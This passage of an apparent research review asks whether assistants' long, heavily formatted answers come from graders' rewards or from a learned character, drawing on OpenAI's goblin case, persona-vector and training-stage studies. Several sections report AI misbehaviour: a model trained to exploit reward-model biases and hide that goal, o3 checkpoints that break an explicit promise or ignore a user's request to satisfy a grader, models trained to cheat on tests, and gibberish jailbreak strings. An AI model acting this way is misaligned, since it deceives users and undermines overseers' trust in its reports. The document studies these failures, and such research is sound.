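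Some researchers regard unrequested formatting as a skill that models ought to have. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDEval*, built a benchmark of 20,000 tasks to measure it. After a model answers a question, GPT-4o rewrites the answer in Markdown and leaves the content as it is. The score depends on how few changes to the structure the rewrite required:

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to match the rewrite}}{\text{length of the longer version's structure}}$$

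The benchmark scores an answer by how little GPT-4o would change its formatting, from close to 0 for a plain answer that it would fill with headers and lists to 1 for an answer that it would leave alone. GPT-4o scored well, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well as the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. These results are less surprising given that GPT-4o sets the standard. The scores matched human preferences 84.1% of the time. But the team chose only tasks that it thought deserved a well-formatted answer, so a model cannot lose points for using headers in reply to a simple question. The team also fine-tuned weaker open models until they formatted about as well as GPT-4o. A developer who shared the team's view of readability would produce heavily formatted assistants on purpose.

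### OpenAI's goblins

Companies rarely trace a model's habit to a particular reward and publish the result. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) does so for its models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The case shows how a reward for style can have unintended effects, though it doesn't involve length or formatting.

OpenAI first noticed ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff began to check its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody was alarmed, because a single use of the word in an answer is harmless.

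The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again. This time it found them mostly in responses to users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of several ChatGPT personalities. In the system prompt for Nerdy, OpenAI told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

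The prompt could explain some of this, because a playful mentor might well talk about goblins. But the numbers had risen from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected that training also played a part. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

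OpenAI still had to explain the goblins that appeared without the Nerdy prompt. It had applied the reward only when that prompt was present, so it tracked how often the creature words came up during training with and without the prompt. Mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if they had tripled from 100 to 300 per 10,000 answers with the prompt, they might have risen from 2 to 6 without it. Creatures remained much rarer in answers without the prompt, but the reward had affected those answers even though it never scored them.

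OpenAI describes a feedback loop that may have strengthened the habit. Rewarded answers sometimes mentioned a creature, so the model began to write about creatures more often. Some of the model's answers then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words even more likely. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins and an excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

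OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy setting in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often once Nerdy was gone. But GPT-5.5, which had begun training before anyone found the cause, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The full wording of the instruction is in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

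The evidence that the reward caused the habit is good, but OpenAI did not report the most direct test, which would be to repeat the training without the reward and count how often the model mentions goblins. The 76.2% figure, like a win rate, measures how consistent the preference was, not how strong. How much the feedback loop contributed is less certain. OpenAI found creature words in the fine-tuning data but did not measure their effect, and GPT-5.5 may also have been trained with the faulty reward.

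Long answers and heavy formatting would spread even more easily than the goblins did, because the goblin reward applied only under one optional personality, while public votes and many graders favour longer or more formatted answers across ordinary questions. Sun and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments suggest that reusing a model's answers as training examples would pass on their layout as well as their words. It is a separate question whether the goblins spread as part of a playful character or simply as a turn of phrase.

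### What outsiders can infer

Someone who had only GPT-5.5's answers could have counted the mentions of goblins but would probably have been wrong about their origin. The model had no Nerdy setting, so fantasy fiction in its pretraining data or a naturally whimsical character would have seemed likely explanations. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward because it could read the scores of individual answers and follow the habit through training. The same method would work for bullet points or length. OpenAI would compare the scores of long and short answers to the same task, then check whether the model's answers got longer wherever the reward favoured length. Its account of the goblins doesn't include this comparison.

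Outside observers can probably learn the most from large changes between closely related models, such as GLM's, but they cannot tell which of the developer's changes was responsible. A difference between ChatGPT and its API would be more direct evidence of the developer's choices, if both use the same underlying model.

Published rules help to date a developer's intentions, but they are hard to interpret without knowing whether the rule or the model's habit came first. OpenAI may have written Markdown into its 2024 defaults because it wanted the model to use it, or because the model already did and users seemed to like it. Guo and Wolfe describe the Model Spec as a document that OpenAI keeps revising as it collects feedback, so the rules and the model's habits probably influence each other.

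## Evidence from base models, training stages and model internals

If an assistant's style comes from human writing, some of that style should already be present in the base model, before any grader has scored an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base models behind their assistants, so researchers study open models instead. Some developers of open models publish versions from before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

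### Comparing a chat model with its base model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared base and chat models token by token. They asked Llama 2 7B Chat 1,000 questions. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The chat model's token was the base model's top-ranked token 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. In an answer about Chihuahuas, for example, the two models agreed on the name of the breed and most of the facts about its size.

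Most of the remaining differences concerned style. The chat model was much more likely to open with "Thank you" or "Great question", to add a "However" and to finish with a reminder. It was also more likely to produce tokens that lead into a list, such as "Here", "including" and "1". The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on. A base model will readily continue a list once the first item is in place, but it often would not have started one.

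This kind of count can miss a large change in length. Suppose a base model stops after each sentence one time in three, and a chat model one time in six. The average answer doubles, from three sentences to six. But both models are more likely to continue than to stop after each sentence, so their rankings of the next token may look much the same.

The shift in style did not require preference training. Lin and colleagues found a similarly small share of changed tokens, and many of the same words, in Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, which had only supervised fine-tuning. Graders may still have influenced the style indirectly, because developers often take their example answers from an existing assistant, which may have learned its style from a grader.

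Lin and colleagues also tried to produce the style without any fine-tuning. They put a system prompt and three sample answers before each question and let the base model continue the text. On a test of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat the tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B.

However, the sample answers affirmed the question, gave some background, went through items or steps in detail and closed with an engaging summary. A base model that writes lists after three such samples is following its prompt, so its lists are weak evidence of what it would do by default. With plainer samples, such as a few energy sources separated by commas, base models could still answer questions, but people often liked the results less. With no samples, the models sometimes repeated the question or made up new ones.

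So a base model can easily produce this style. The persona selection model also requires that the base model associate the style with a helpful assistant. A better test would use a transcript that labels one speaker as an AI assistant but contains no sample answers.

Even that test has become harder to interpret, because recent base models have learned from web pages that include chatbots' answers. Marks and colleagues expect that an assistant whose developer didn't shape its emotional language would mostly copy expressions from its pretraining data, especially those of earlier AI assistants. Layout could be copied in the same way. A new base model that writes bullets after the word "Assistant" might have learned this from ChatGPT's answers, and indirectly from the graders used to train ChatGPT.

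Training a model on descriptions of an assistant's style may be enough to make it write in that style. Marks and colleagues cite two such experiments. In the first, Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, although the training had included no examples of this. In the second, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only during evaluations. It then added them when it could tell it was being evaluated. Type hints are a matter of style, so this is fairly close to a test of formatting. A later model could, in principle, learn to use bullet points from articles that complain about ChatGPT's use of them.

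### How habits change from stage to stage

In one of the training experiments described earlier, Zhang and colleagues' Llama 3 model used lists in about a quarter of its answers after supervised fine-tuning alone, but almost never used bold text. Nearly all the bold text came later, with preference training, so the two habits may need different explanations.

Olmo 3 allows finer measurements because its developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from every stage of training. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* uses them to count how often the model says it may be undergoing a test. The rate was about 1% during pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised it sharply, DPO nearly eliminated the increase, and reinforcement learning raised it again. The rate was about twice as high in a later 32-billion-parameter version,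 which differs from the earlier one only in having had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found a similar reversal in the 7-billion-parameter assistant, whose safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during DPO. If length or formatting behaves like this, comparing the base model with the finished assistant could hide two large changes that partly cancel out.

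They could also predict much of DPO's effect without running it. For each preference pair, they measured how far the difference between the model's internal responses to the winning and losing answers pointed towards each value. The rank correlation between these predictions and the actual changes was 0.741. A simpler forecast for formatting would count bullets in the winning and losing answers, but it would probably miss something, because lists became more common in Zhang and colleagues' experiment even under a reward model that was nearly neutral about them.

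It may be possible to find the individual training examples responsible. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire used Ai2's open training data to trace unwanted behaviour to particular examples, then tested fixes that preserved the gains in capability. Counting words and bullets at each Olmo checkpoint would be far easier than detecting values or remarks about tests, and would show which training stage adds length and formatting.

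### Character traits inside the network

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait, push the activations along it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If bullets and long answers belong to the Assistant's character, pushing a model away from that character should also change the length and formatting of its answers.

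In one of the experiments on character traits that Marks and colleagues review, Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) found directions in model activations, which they call persona vectors, for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Pushing a model along one of these directions caused the corresponding behaviour. Training data, system prompts and examples could all move a model along the same directions. The direction for evil could be broken down into more specific features, including ones for insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories, which were also active on pretraining text about those subjects.

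Traits can be linked strongly enough that narrow training changes a model broadly. For example, training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Miles Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature inside GPT-4o that could strengthen or suppress this misbehaviour. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, which suggests that the training had moved the model towards a kind of character it had learned in pretraining.

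Christina Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' activations that separates the Assistant from other characters, which they called the "Assistant Axis". The Assistant sits at one end, near helpful, professional characters. Pushing a model away from that end seemed to make it lose track of being an AI assistant, and emotional conversations could cause a similar drift. The axis also exists in the base models, where it appears to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

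An Assistant that resembles a helpful professional might well use bullets and headers as a consultant does, which would fit the character explanation. But the traits that Marks and colleagues list from this research don't include length or layout. A direct test would be to steer a model along the Assistant Axis in small steps and count the words and bullets in its answers at each step. If the model still used headers when it answered as another character, such as a pirate, that would suggest the headers are a habit separate from the Assistant character.

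Evidence that changing a recognised character trait also changes the layout would be more useful than finding an internal direction for bullet points. Such a direction would not be enough on its own, because reward models also contain directions for length and formatting, which let researchers edit the models to reduce bias, and these don't show that a reward model has a character.

Marks and colleagues caution that this line of research may lead researchers to overestimate how much of an assistant's character comes from its base model. Some of an assistant's features are not carried over from pretraining, and if those are harder to interpret than the others, researchers will mostly find the ones that were carried over.

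### Traits that spread together

Length, bullets and flattery could also increase together without a shared character, because rewarding one feature strengthens those that tend to accompany it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that the change in such an unrewarded trait over one training step follows an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. For a trait that one can measure from the text alone, such as length, it reduces to

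$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer, T is its average over all the model's answers, and ω is an answer's probability after the step divided by its probability before.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and lists appear in 70% of the good ones and 30% of the poor ones, or 50% overall. One step of training makes every good answer 10% more likely and every poor one 10% less likely. Good answers now make up 55% of the total, and lists appear in

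$$0.55 \times 0.7 + 0.45 \times 0.3 = 0.52$$

or 52% of answers. The reward ignored lists, but they still became two points more common, and further steps would add to this.

To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were right, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation closely matched the measured change.

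However, following suggestions was useful in this experiment, because a small model that struggles with arithmetic does better with a suggestion that is right half the time than with a guess among four options. A simulation in the same study is closer to the case of formatting. It gave a simple policy 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts and rewarded only a hidden measure of quality. A trait that had no effect on the reward became more common if it correlated positively with quality and rarer if it correlated negatively.

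The equation accounts for a change after the fact. It does not forecast one, since ω depends on the model's probabilities after the update.

### Do assistants aim to please the grader?

A single disposition could still cause all these habits. A model that had learned to produce whatever graders reward would write long answers, format heavily, flatter the user and sound confident, because many graders reward all four.

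In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and others taught a model about biases in reward models, then deliberately trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that its training had never rewarded. The researchers trained the model to conceal this objective too, and four teams then investigated it to test auditing methods. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released an open version for further tests.

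The model also picked up biases that training had not rewarded. This is good evidence of a single disposition, because a separate reward for each habit could not explain it. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model to exploit graders, so the experiment shows only that a model can have this disposition. Ordinary training may or may not produce it.

It is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it aims to please the grader or the developer, because both aims lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two aims by changing what a model has learned about its grader. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

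Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy tends to write in the style that the grader prefers in its own documents, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'.

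The documents describe only what people and graders prefer. If they described how AI models behave, a model could imitate the description, as in the Pangolin experiment. The documents must also describe two parties with opposing preferences. An early version covered only one party, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that the documents attributed to European law, reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. When the documents described opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whether each of three specially trained models aimed to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership.

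Højmark and colleagues then tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities, not specifically to make it please a grader. It included no safety training, so the checkpoints differ from the released o3. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints chose the option the grader favored more often, even when the choice was only between single and double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed comparatively little over training.

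Another test forced the model to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping an explicit promise. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| o3 checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference matters more than the individual rates. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its usual level. The team attributes this drop to how often the documents mention honesty. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% is close to its usual level.

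Some checkpoints wrote openly about the grader in their reasoning. In an example the team picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but attached data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. The model ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader.

Training a model to cheat on tests strengthens its tendency to follow the grader's preference. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards that preference by 33 percentage points on average, and a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. This case falls between the deliberate experiment and the o3 run. The training taught one kind of cheating, but the model also became more responsive to graders in tests it had not trained on.

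*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the o3 experiment on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does little to undermine the o3 finding, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes reward-seeking.

These tests concern code and honesty, and a model may behave differently in conversation. Højmark and colleagues suggest that it might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training, but rely in ordinary chat on rules of thumb about what satisfies users. Their method would be easy to apply to formatting, since choosing between bullets and paragraphs is a matter of style, like choosing between quotation marks. One copy of an assistant would learn that graders prefer bullets and users prefer paragraphs, and the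 other would learn the reverse.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test qualitative arguments about why traits spread. One such argument is that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training becomes more varied. *Physics of RL* supports this argument with a toy model in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

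Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, split evenly across the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task is reinforced by 100 updates if there are ten kinds, but by only ten updates if there are a hundred. A strategy that works on every task is reinforced by all 1,000 updates in both cases.

If most graders score longer answers higher, then writing more raises the score on nearly every prompt, and a model can learn to do it without representing a grader at all. Changing the graders' preference would distinguish this fixed habit from reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model would shorten its answers as soon as it learned that graders now preferred short ones, while a model with a fixed habit would keep writing long answers until training with the new scores weakened the habit.

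## Does a character explain the habits?

A supporter of the persona selection model can redescribe most of the results so far as facts about a character. For example, they could say that an assistant that has learned to use bold text has become a character who likes emphasis. Whether the character adds anything to the explanation depends on the exact claims of the persona selection model and what evidence would count against them.

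### What Marks and colleagues claim

In the formal version, post-training moves weight between many possible versions of the Assistant, some helpful, some rude and some manipulative. The result is a distribution over versions, not a single one, so the system prompt and the conversation continue to influence which version replies. With c for a version of the character, the update is Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

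If a network gives equal weight to two versions of the Assistant, one that puts lists in 80% of its answers and one that puts them in 20%, half of the network's answers will contain lists. One training answer with a list makes the first version four times as likely as the second, which raises the share of lists to 68%. After five such answers, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the first version, and the share is just under 80%. It can't go above 80% because neither version uses lists more often than that. A reward for lists could push the share close to 100%.

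Marks and colleagues hold that post-training refines the character as well as selecting it, so they are not committed to the ceiling. They also accept that post-training can teach new abilities. For example, no one in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's syntax for calling tools, so the network learns it later, as something the Assistant knows. They do not claim that the Assistant is one consistent person, that the network always stays in character, or that it portrays the character well.

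With so many allowances, it is hard to say what would refute the model. Marks and colleagues say it would count against the model if assistants behaved in ways extremely different from any real person, fictional character or other persona in the training text. They add that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour fits this description.

In their better examples, there is also no apparent reason for training to have rewarded the behaviour. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a thought about hiding its secret goal, it named paperclips, a common obsession of rogue AIs in thought experiments and fiction. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, claimed that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. The model taking on the character of a 19th-century speaker would explain this claim, whereas a reward for old bird names would not.

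By that standard, long and heavily formatted answers are poor evidence for a character, because many graders reward them. It is hard to imagine a grader rewarding Claude for writing "our ancestors" in the answer about sugar, but graders clearly do reward the headers, bold phrases and bullets in the same answer. Marks and colleagues don't discuss that formatting.

### The awkward cases

Marks and colleagues discuss three kinds of behaviour that seem to conflict with their view, but long answers and heavy formatting are not among them. Models make mistakes that no educated person would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They also contradict themselves. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it does, answered "No", and then apologised. Finally, researchers have used automated search to find strings of near-gibberish that can make a model comply with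 harmful requests.

The defence in all three cases is that the network is portraying the Assistant, but badly. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know the right figure. The line would stop being a portrayal of the character only if the number served some other purpose, such as a coded message to the reader.

This defence does not work well for padding. A model miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it lacks an ability, but it is able to answer "Canberra" without adding a paragraph. Most of the models in Freeburg's test dropped all their formatting when the prompt asked for plain paragraphs, and those in Dubois and colleagues' experiment changed how much detail they gave after a one-line instruction.

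The best reply is that a model may be able to write briefly but fail to recognize when the reader wants a short answer. With a prompt like "42", a person would be unsure too. One could test this by asking a model how long a good answer to a question would be, then asking the question. If it recommends one word for the capital of Australia but then writes a paragraph, misjudging what the reader wants doesn't explain the length.

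Self-contradiction also has a competing explanation. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report the same behaviour when they ask Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13. Marks and colleagues guess that the network has learned two incompatible things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it says "No" to yes-or-no questions about simple sums. Murray and colleagues instead attribute such failures to accidental patterns in separately assembled chunks of training data.

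The researchers could not inspect Anthropic's data, so they looked for a similar failure in Tülu 3, an open model whose developer published its training examples. Tülu 3 denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data includes about 250 questions of the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer that rejects the premise. The model had learned to reject questions of this form, whether or not the claim was true. When the researchers retrained models with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that accepted true claims, the false denials became less common.

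Both explanations could be true, since the network may have learned from those 250 examples that the Assistant contradicts people. But only the data explanation helped fix the problem, by showing what to change. A character explanation of bullet points may be redundant in the same way.

### Human writers who pad and itemise

The case for a character begins with style, which is part of what makes a character recognisable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever persists across the documents of one speaker, including traits, values and style. The speaker can still be formal at work and casual with friends, as long as the persona and the situation together predict the text. Learning who writes in bullets, and when, therefore helps a network predict text.

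Human writing offers plenty of candidates. Each has a different reason for the habit, so each should bring different habits along with it:

| Writer | Reason for length or lists | What else an assistant modelled on this writer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Student writing for an examiner | More words may earn more marks | Restate the question, and pad most when unsure of the answer |
| Author of a reference manual | Readers look up one item and skip the rest | Use many headers but keep each entry short and impersonal |
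| Author of a listicle | Each new item keeps the reader scrolling | Give trivial and important points equal space |
| Consultant preparing slides | The speaker will supply the connections aloud | Write fragments and leave out the reasoning between them |
| Eager helper | Leaving something out might let the reader down | Offer extras that no one asked for |
| Earlier chatbot | Its own training favoured such answers | Copy the set phrases along with the layout |

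The labelled fragments in the sugar answer resemble a slide deck, and DeepSeek's aim to be "helpful and engaging" when a user typed only "1" sounds like the eager helper. An assistant could also combine several of these. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes a view in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers.

Research on model internals supports the more general claim that post-training builds on characters learned earlier. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracts directions for four character traits from early checkpoints of Olmo 3 and applies them to the finished 7-billion-parameter assistant, where they still change its behaviour. The researchers conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only "tunes its volume". If layout works the same way, a grader that favours bullets would be strengthening a habit the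 model had already learned from some human writers, and both the grader and the character would help explain the formatting.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) provides more direct evidence that human characters can influence an assistant. The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of short stories about people who ask for and give advice, then tested the models in ordinary chats. In one experiment, half the stories had a helpful adviser who started talking about bees when told not to do something, and the other half had a dismissive adviser who talked about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The assistant showed the helpful adviser's quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive adviser's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive adviser's quirk more often than the helpful one's.

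In one version of the experiment, both advisers were helpful, but the second was sarcastic, put a numbered list in every reply and ended with a sentence in French. With no system prompt, the model mostly showed the first adviser's quirk. The researchers then told it to adopt the second adviser's features, adding one at a time. They tried two orders, and in both, lists came second, after either sarcasm or French. By the time the model was using both features, the second adviser's quirk dominated. So a network can treat numbered lists as part of a speaker's character, although the experiment never tested lists alone.

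These stories were artificial and were the only fine-tuning data. Their influence became much weaker when the researchers fine-tuned a base model on a mix of the stories and text resembling ordinary pretraining data. The experiments show that an assistant can acquire a character's habits in this way, but they do not show that assistants' use of bullets came from a character.

Earlier chatbots are the closest and most recent template for a current assistant. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an essay posted online, points out that the first proper chatbot had no such template to imitate. The robots in fiction often spoke in a stiff, scientific register, and most could do more than reply to messages. Later models could copy their predecessors, but copying can't explain how the habit began. The earliest template, GPT-3.5 Turbo, wasn't wordy either, and gave the shortest answers in Borisov and colleagues'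 test of simple questions.

Later training may also erase much of what a model learns from text about AI. Marks and colleagues cite *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which found that an assistant behaves better when its pretraining data contains more descriptions of well-behaved AI, and worse when it contains more descriptions of badly behaved AI. The study also tested narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and post-training removed most of the effect on those traits. If style is like these traits, a habit of using bullets copied from old ChatGPT transcripts would last only where post-training rewarded it or didn't affect it.

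Several of the kinds of human writing that models imitate were also shaped by some kind of grader. Students pad their essays because they expect examiners to reward it, and listicle writers itemise because clicks earn money. On StackExchange, the answer with more votes is usually the longer one. A model that learns from this writing picks up habits that human judges encouraged before any AI company collected preference data. Even a base model's habits can therefore be both learned from human text and produced by a grader.

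### What the character leaves unexplained

In the training experiments, the habits closely followed the grader in both direction and size. For example, correcting a length bias in the grader reversed most of the increase in answer length that training had caused.

One can consistently defend the character explanation by saying that the character changes along with the evidence, but then all the information about which way the habit will move comes from the grader. In Borisov and colleagues' test, GLM-4.5 was the wordiest model and GLM-4.7 was one of the tersest. Someone who understood GLM-4.5's character perfectly would not have known that this change was coming.

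The padding can also exceed anything in the list of templates. GLM-4.5 typically added about 1,200 characters to its answers to prompts such as ":)". Few students, consultants or eager helpers would do that, so it comes close to meeting Marks and colleagues' criterion for evidence against their view. They could reply that other chatbots do it and that chatbots count as personas, but then any strange habit would become persona-like once enough chatbots had it, which would make the criterion very hard to meet.

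Length can also depend on superficial features of the question. Tülu 3's training data includes tasks in which the model extracts information from a passage. These tasks have headings such as "Context:" and one-word answers. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 logic questions in this style without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving a single word where it had reasoned step by step, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which had not trained on Tülu 3's data, hardly changed.

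A thorough character should still want to show its reasoning on a hard logic problem, whatever the heading above it. The training data already explains the result. The persona selection model also allows an explanation based on character, since the prompt can change which version of the Assistant replies, and one version could be a character that answers only "yes" or "no". But one would have to make up that character after seeing the result.

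The way habits spread is harder to interpret. OpenAI's goblins were far more common under Nerdy, but they also turned up in answers that the Nerdy reward never scored. One might expect a playful character's habit to stay with that character, as the quirks in *Story Imprinting* mostly stayed with the matching persona. But Marks and colleagues use the term "persona leakage" for such spread, in which traits of the Assistant appear in other text that the network writes.

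In their coin-toss example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who would ask for a probability calculation if the coin came up heads and for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. Although the model was completing the user's words rather than its own, it continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model usually assigned heads and tails nearly equal probabilities.

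The same set-up could show how far heavy formatting has spread beyond the Assistant's replies. Researchers could have an assistant model write the user's next message, or continue an email with no chat markers around it, and count the bullets. Marks and colleagues report that the output in such settings usually resembles a base model's. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued a bare request for a poem about cats as if it were a line in a programming notebook. If bullets appear only in the Assistant's replies, the habit is specific to that role. The Assistant's character could explain this, but so could the fact that graders score only the Assistant's replies.

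### Positions in between

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about how much the character controls. At one end, the network is an alien agent that only plays the Assistant. At the other, the network is a simulator with no aims of its own, like an operating system, and the Assistant is a person in the simulation. The second view still allows "lightweight" changes outside the character. For example, training that stops a model from producing sexual content may simply add a filter to the simulation's output.

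Formatting could be a surface change of this kind, with the character deciding what to tell the user and a separate learned mechanism arranging it under headers. This explains bold text fairly well, since making a phrase bold adds no content, and one Llama 3 model almost never used bold before preference training but often did afterwards. It doesn't explain length well, because a mechanism that only arranges content can't supply the extra sentences. Breunig complains that Fable 5 still wrote in lists after it stopped using bullets. If that is right, it also suggests that the list shapes the content from the start.

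Marks and colleagues describe a view they call the router, in which post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing which character replies. A company that trains for engagement might get a network that tries out characters until one holds the user's attention, although none of the characters wants attention. In their similar example about honesty, a network can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a lying Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Switching to Bob would mislead the user without any character lying.

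If a router controlled length, it would select a consultant character when the prompt resembled those for which graders rewarded long reports, and a clerk when the prompt resembled a form. Each answer would read like the work of a plausible person, but the reward would explain why the consultant appears so often. A crude router would make Tülu 3's answers suddenly short under a "Context:" heading, but so would a simple association between headings and short answers, with no characters involved.

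*RL creates split personas*, a forum post, proposes how reinforcement learning could create such switching. Each reward teaches a general lesson ("this behaviour is fine") and a conditional one ("this behaviour is fine in situations like this"). Rewards from other kinds of task cancel much of the general lesson, but parts of the conditional one remain. The post is about models that cheat on programming tasks and behave well elsewhere, and it presents no new experiments.

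Answer length would be a convenient way to test the idea. A developer could train a single model with two graders, one that favours long answers in chat and one that favours short answers to programming questions. The model should then give a longer answer to the same question in a chat than in a programming session. But if most graders favour length, little of the training would counteract a general habit of writing long answers, and the model would be wordy everywhere.

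The post compares this idea with the view that models try to please the grader, which Højmark and colleagues' reward-seeking experiments partly support. Its counterexample is a model trained to answer with a single token whenever the prompt contains the word "banana". It seems unlikely that such a model imagines a grader who wants those answers. But split personas do not explain why some models write more about graders as training continues, and the post allows that both views may be right about different behaviour. A commenter who worked on the reward-seeking study agrees that pleasing the grader does not explain everything, but is unsure what the persona selection model would have predicted about it in advance.

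*Story Imprinting* suggests an explanation that relies even less on a character. The researchers propose that the network links a behaviour to an internal state, roughly "a helpful person has just received this kind of message", and repeats the behaviour whenever a similar state occurs. Bullets could be linked to the state of giving advice in the same way, whatever first caused them. The researchers say their finding complicates the persona selection model, because talking about bees when someone says "don't" is not a trait of any coherent person in the pretraining text, and a story about two humans is not direct evidence about who an AI assistant is.

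Some participants in forum discussions during 2026 went further and argued that models trained with strong reinforcement learning no longer act through personas at all. They pointed to models whose private reasoning has become hard for people to read, which would be unexpected if training only selected among human-like characters. Marks and colleagues agree that much larger amounts of post-training could have this effect, though they had not noticed their persona theory becoming a worse guide during 2025. The argument is weaker for bullets and padding. People ordinarily write itemised answers too, so a model could have learned the format from a human character or from reward alone, and the answer itself would not show which.

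### Would a padding character do anything else?

Saying that the Assistant pads its answers because it is the sort of character who pads explains nothing unless the character leads to further predictions. Human text is varied enough to contain examples of almost any style. If assistants had turned out terse, someone could have pointed to telegrams, busy experts and one-line forum replies as the source of a terse character.

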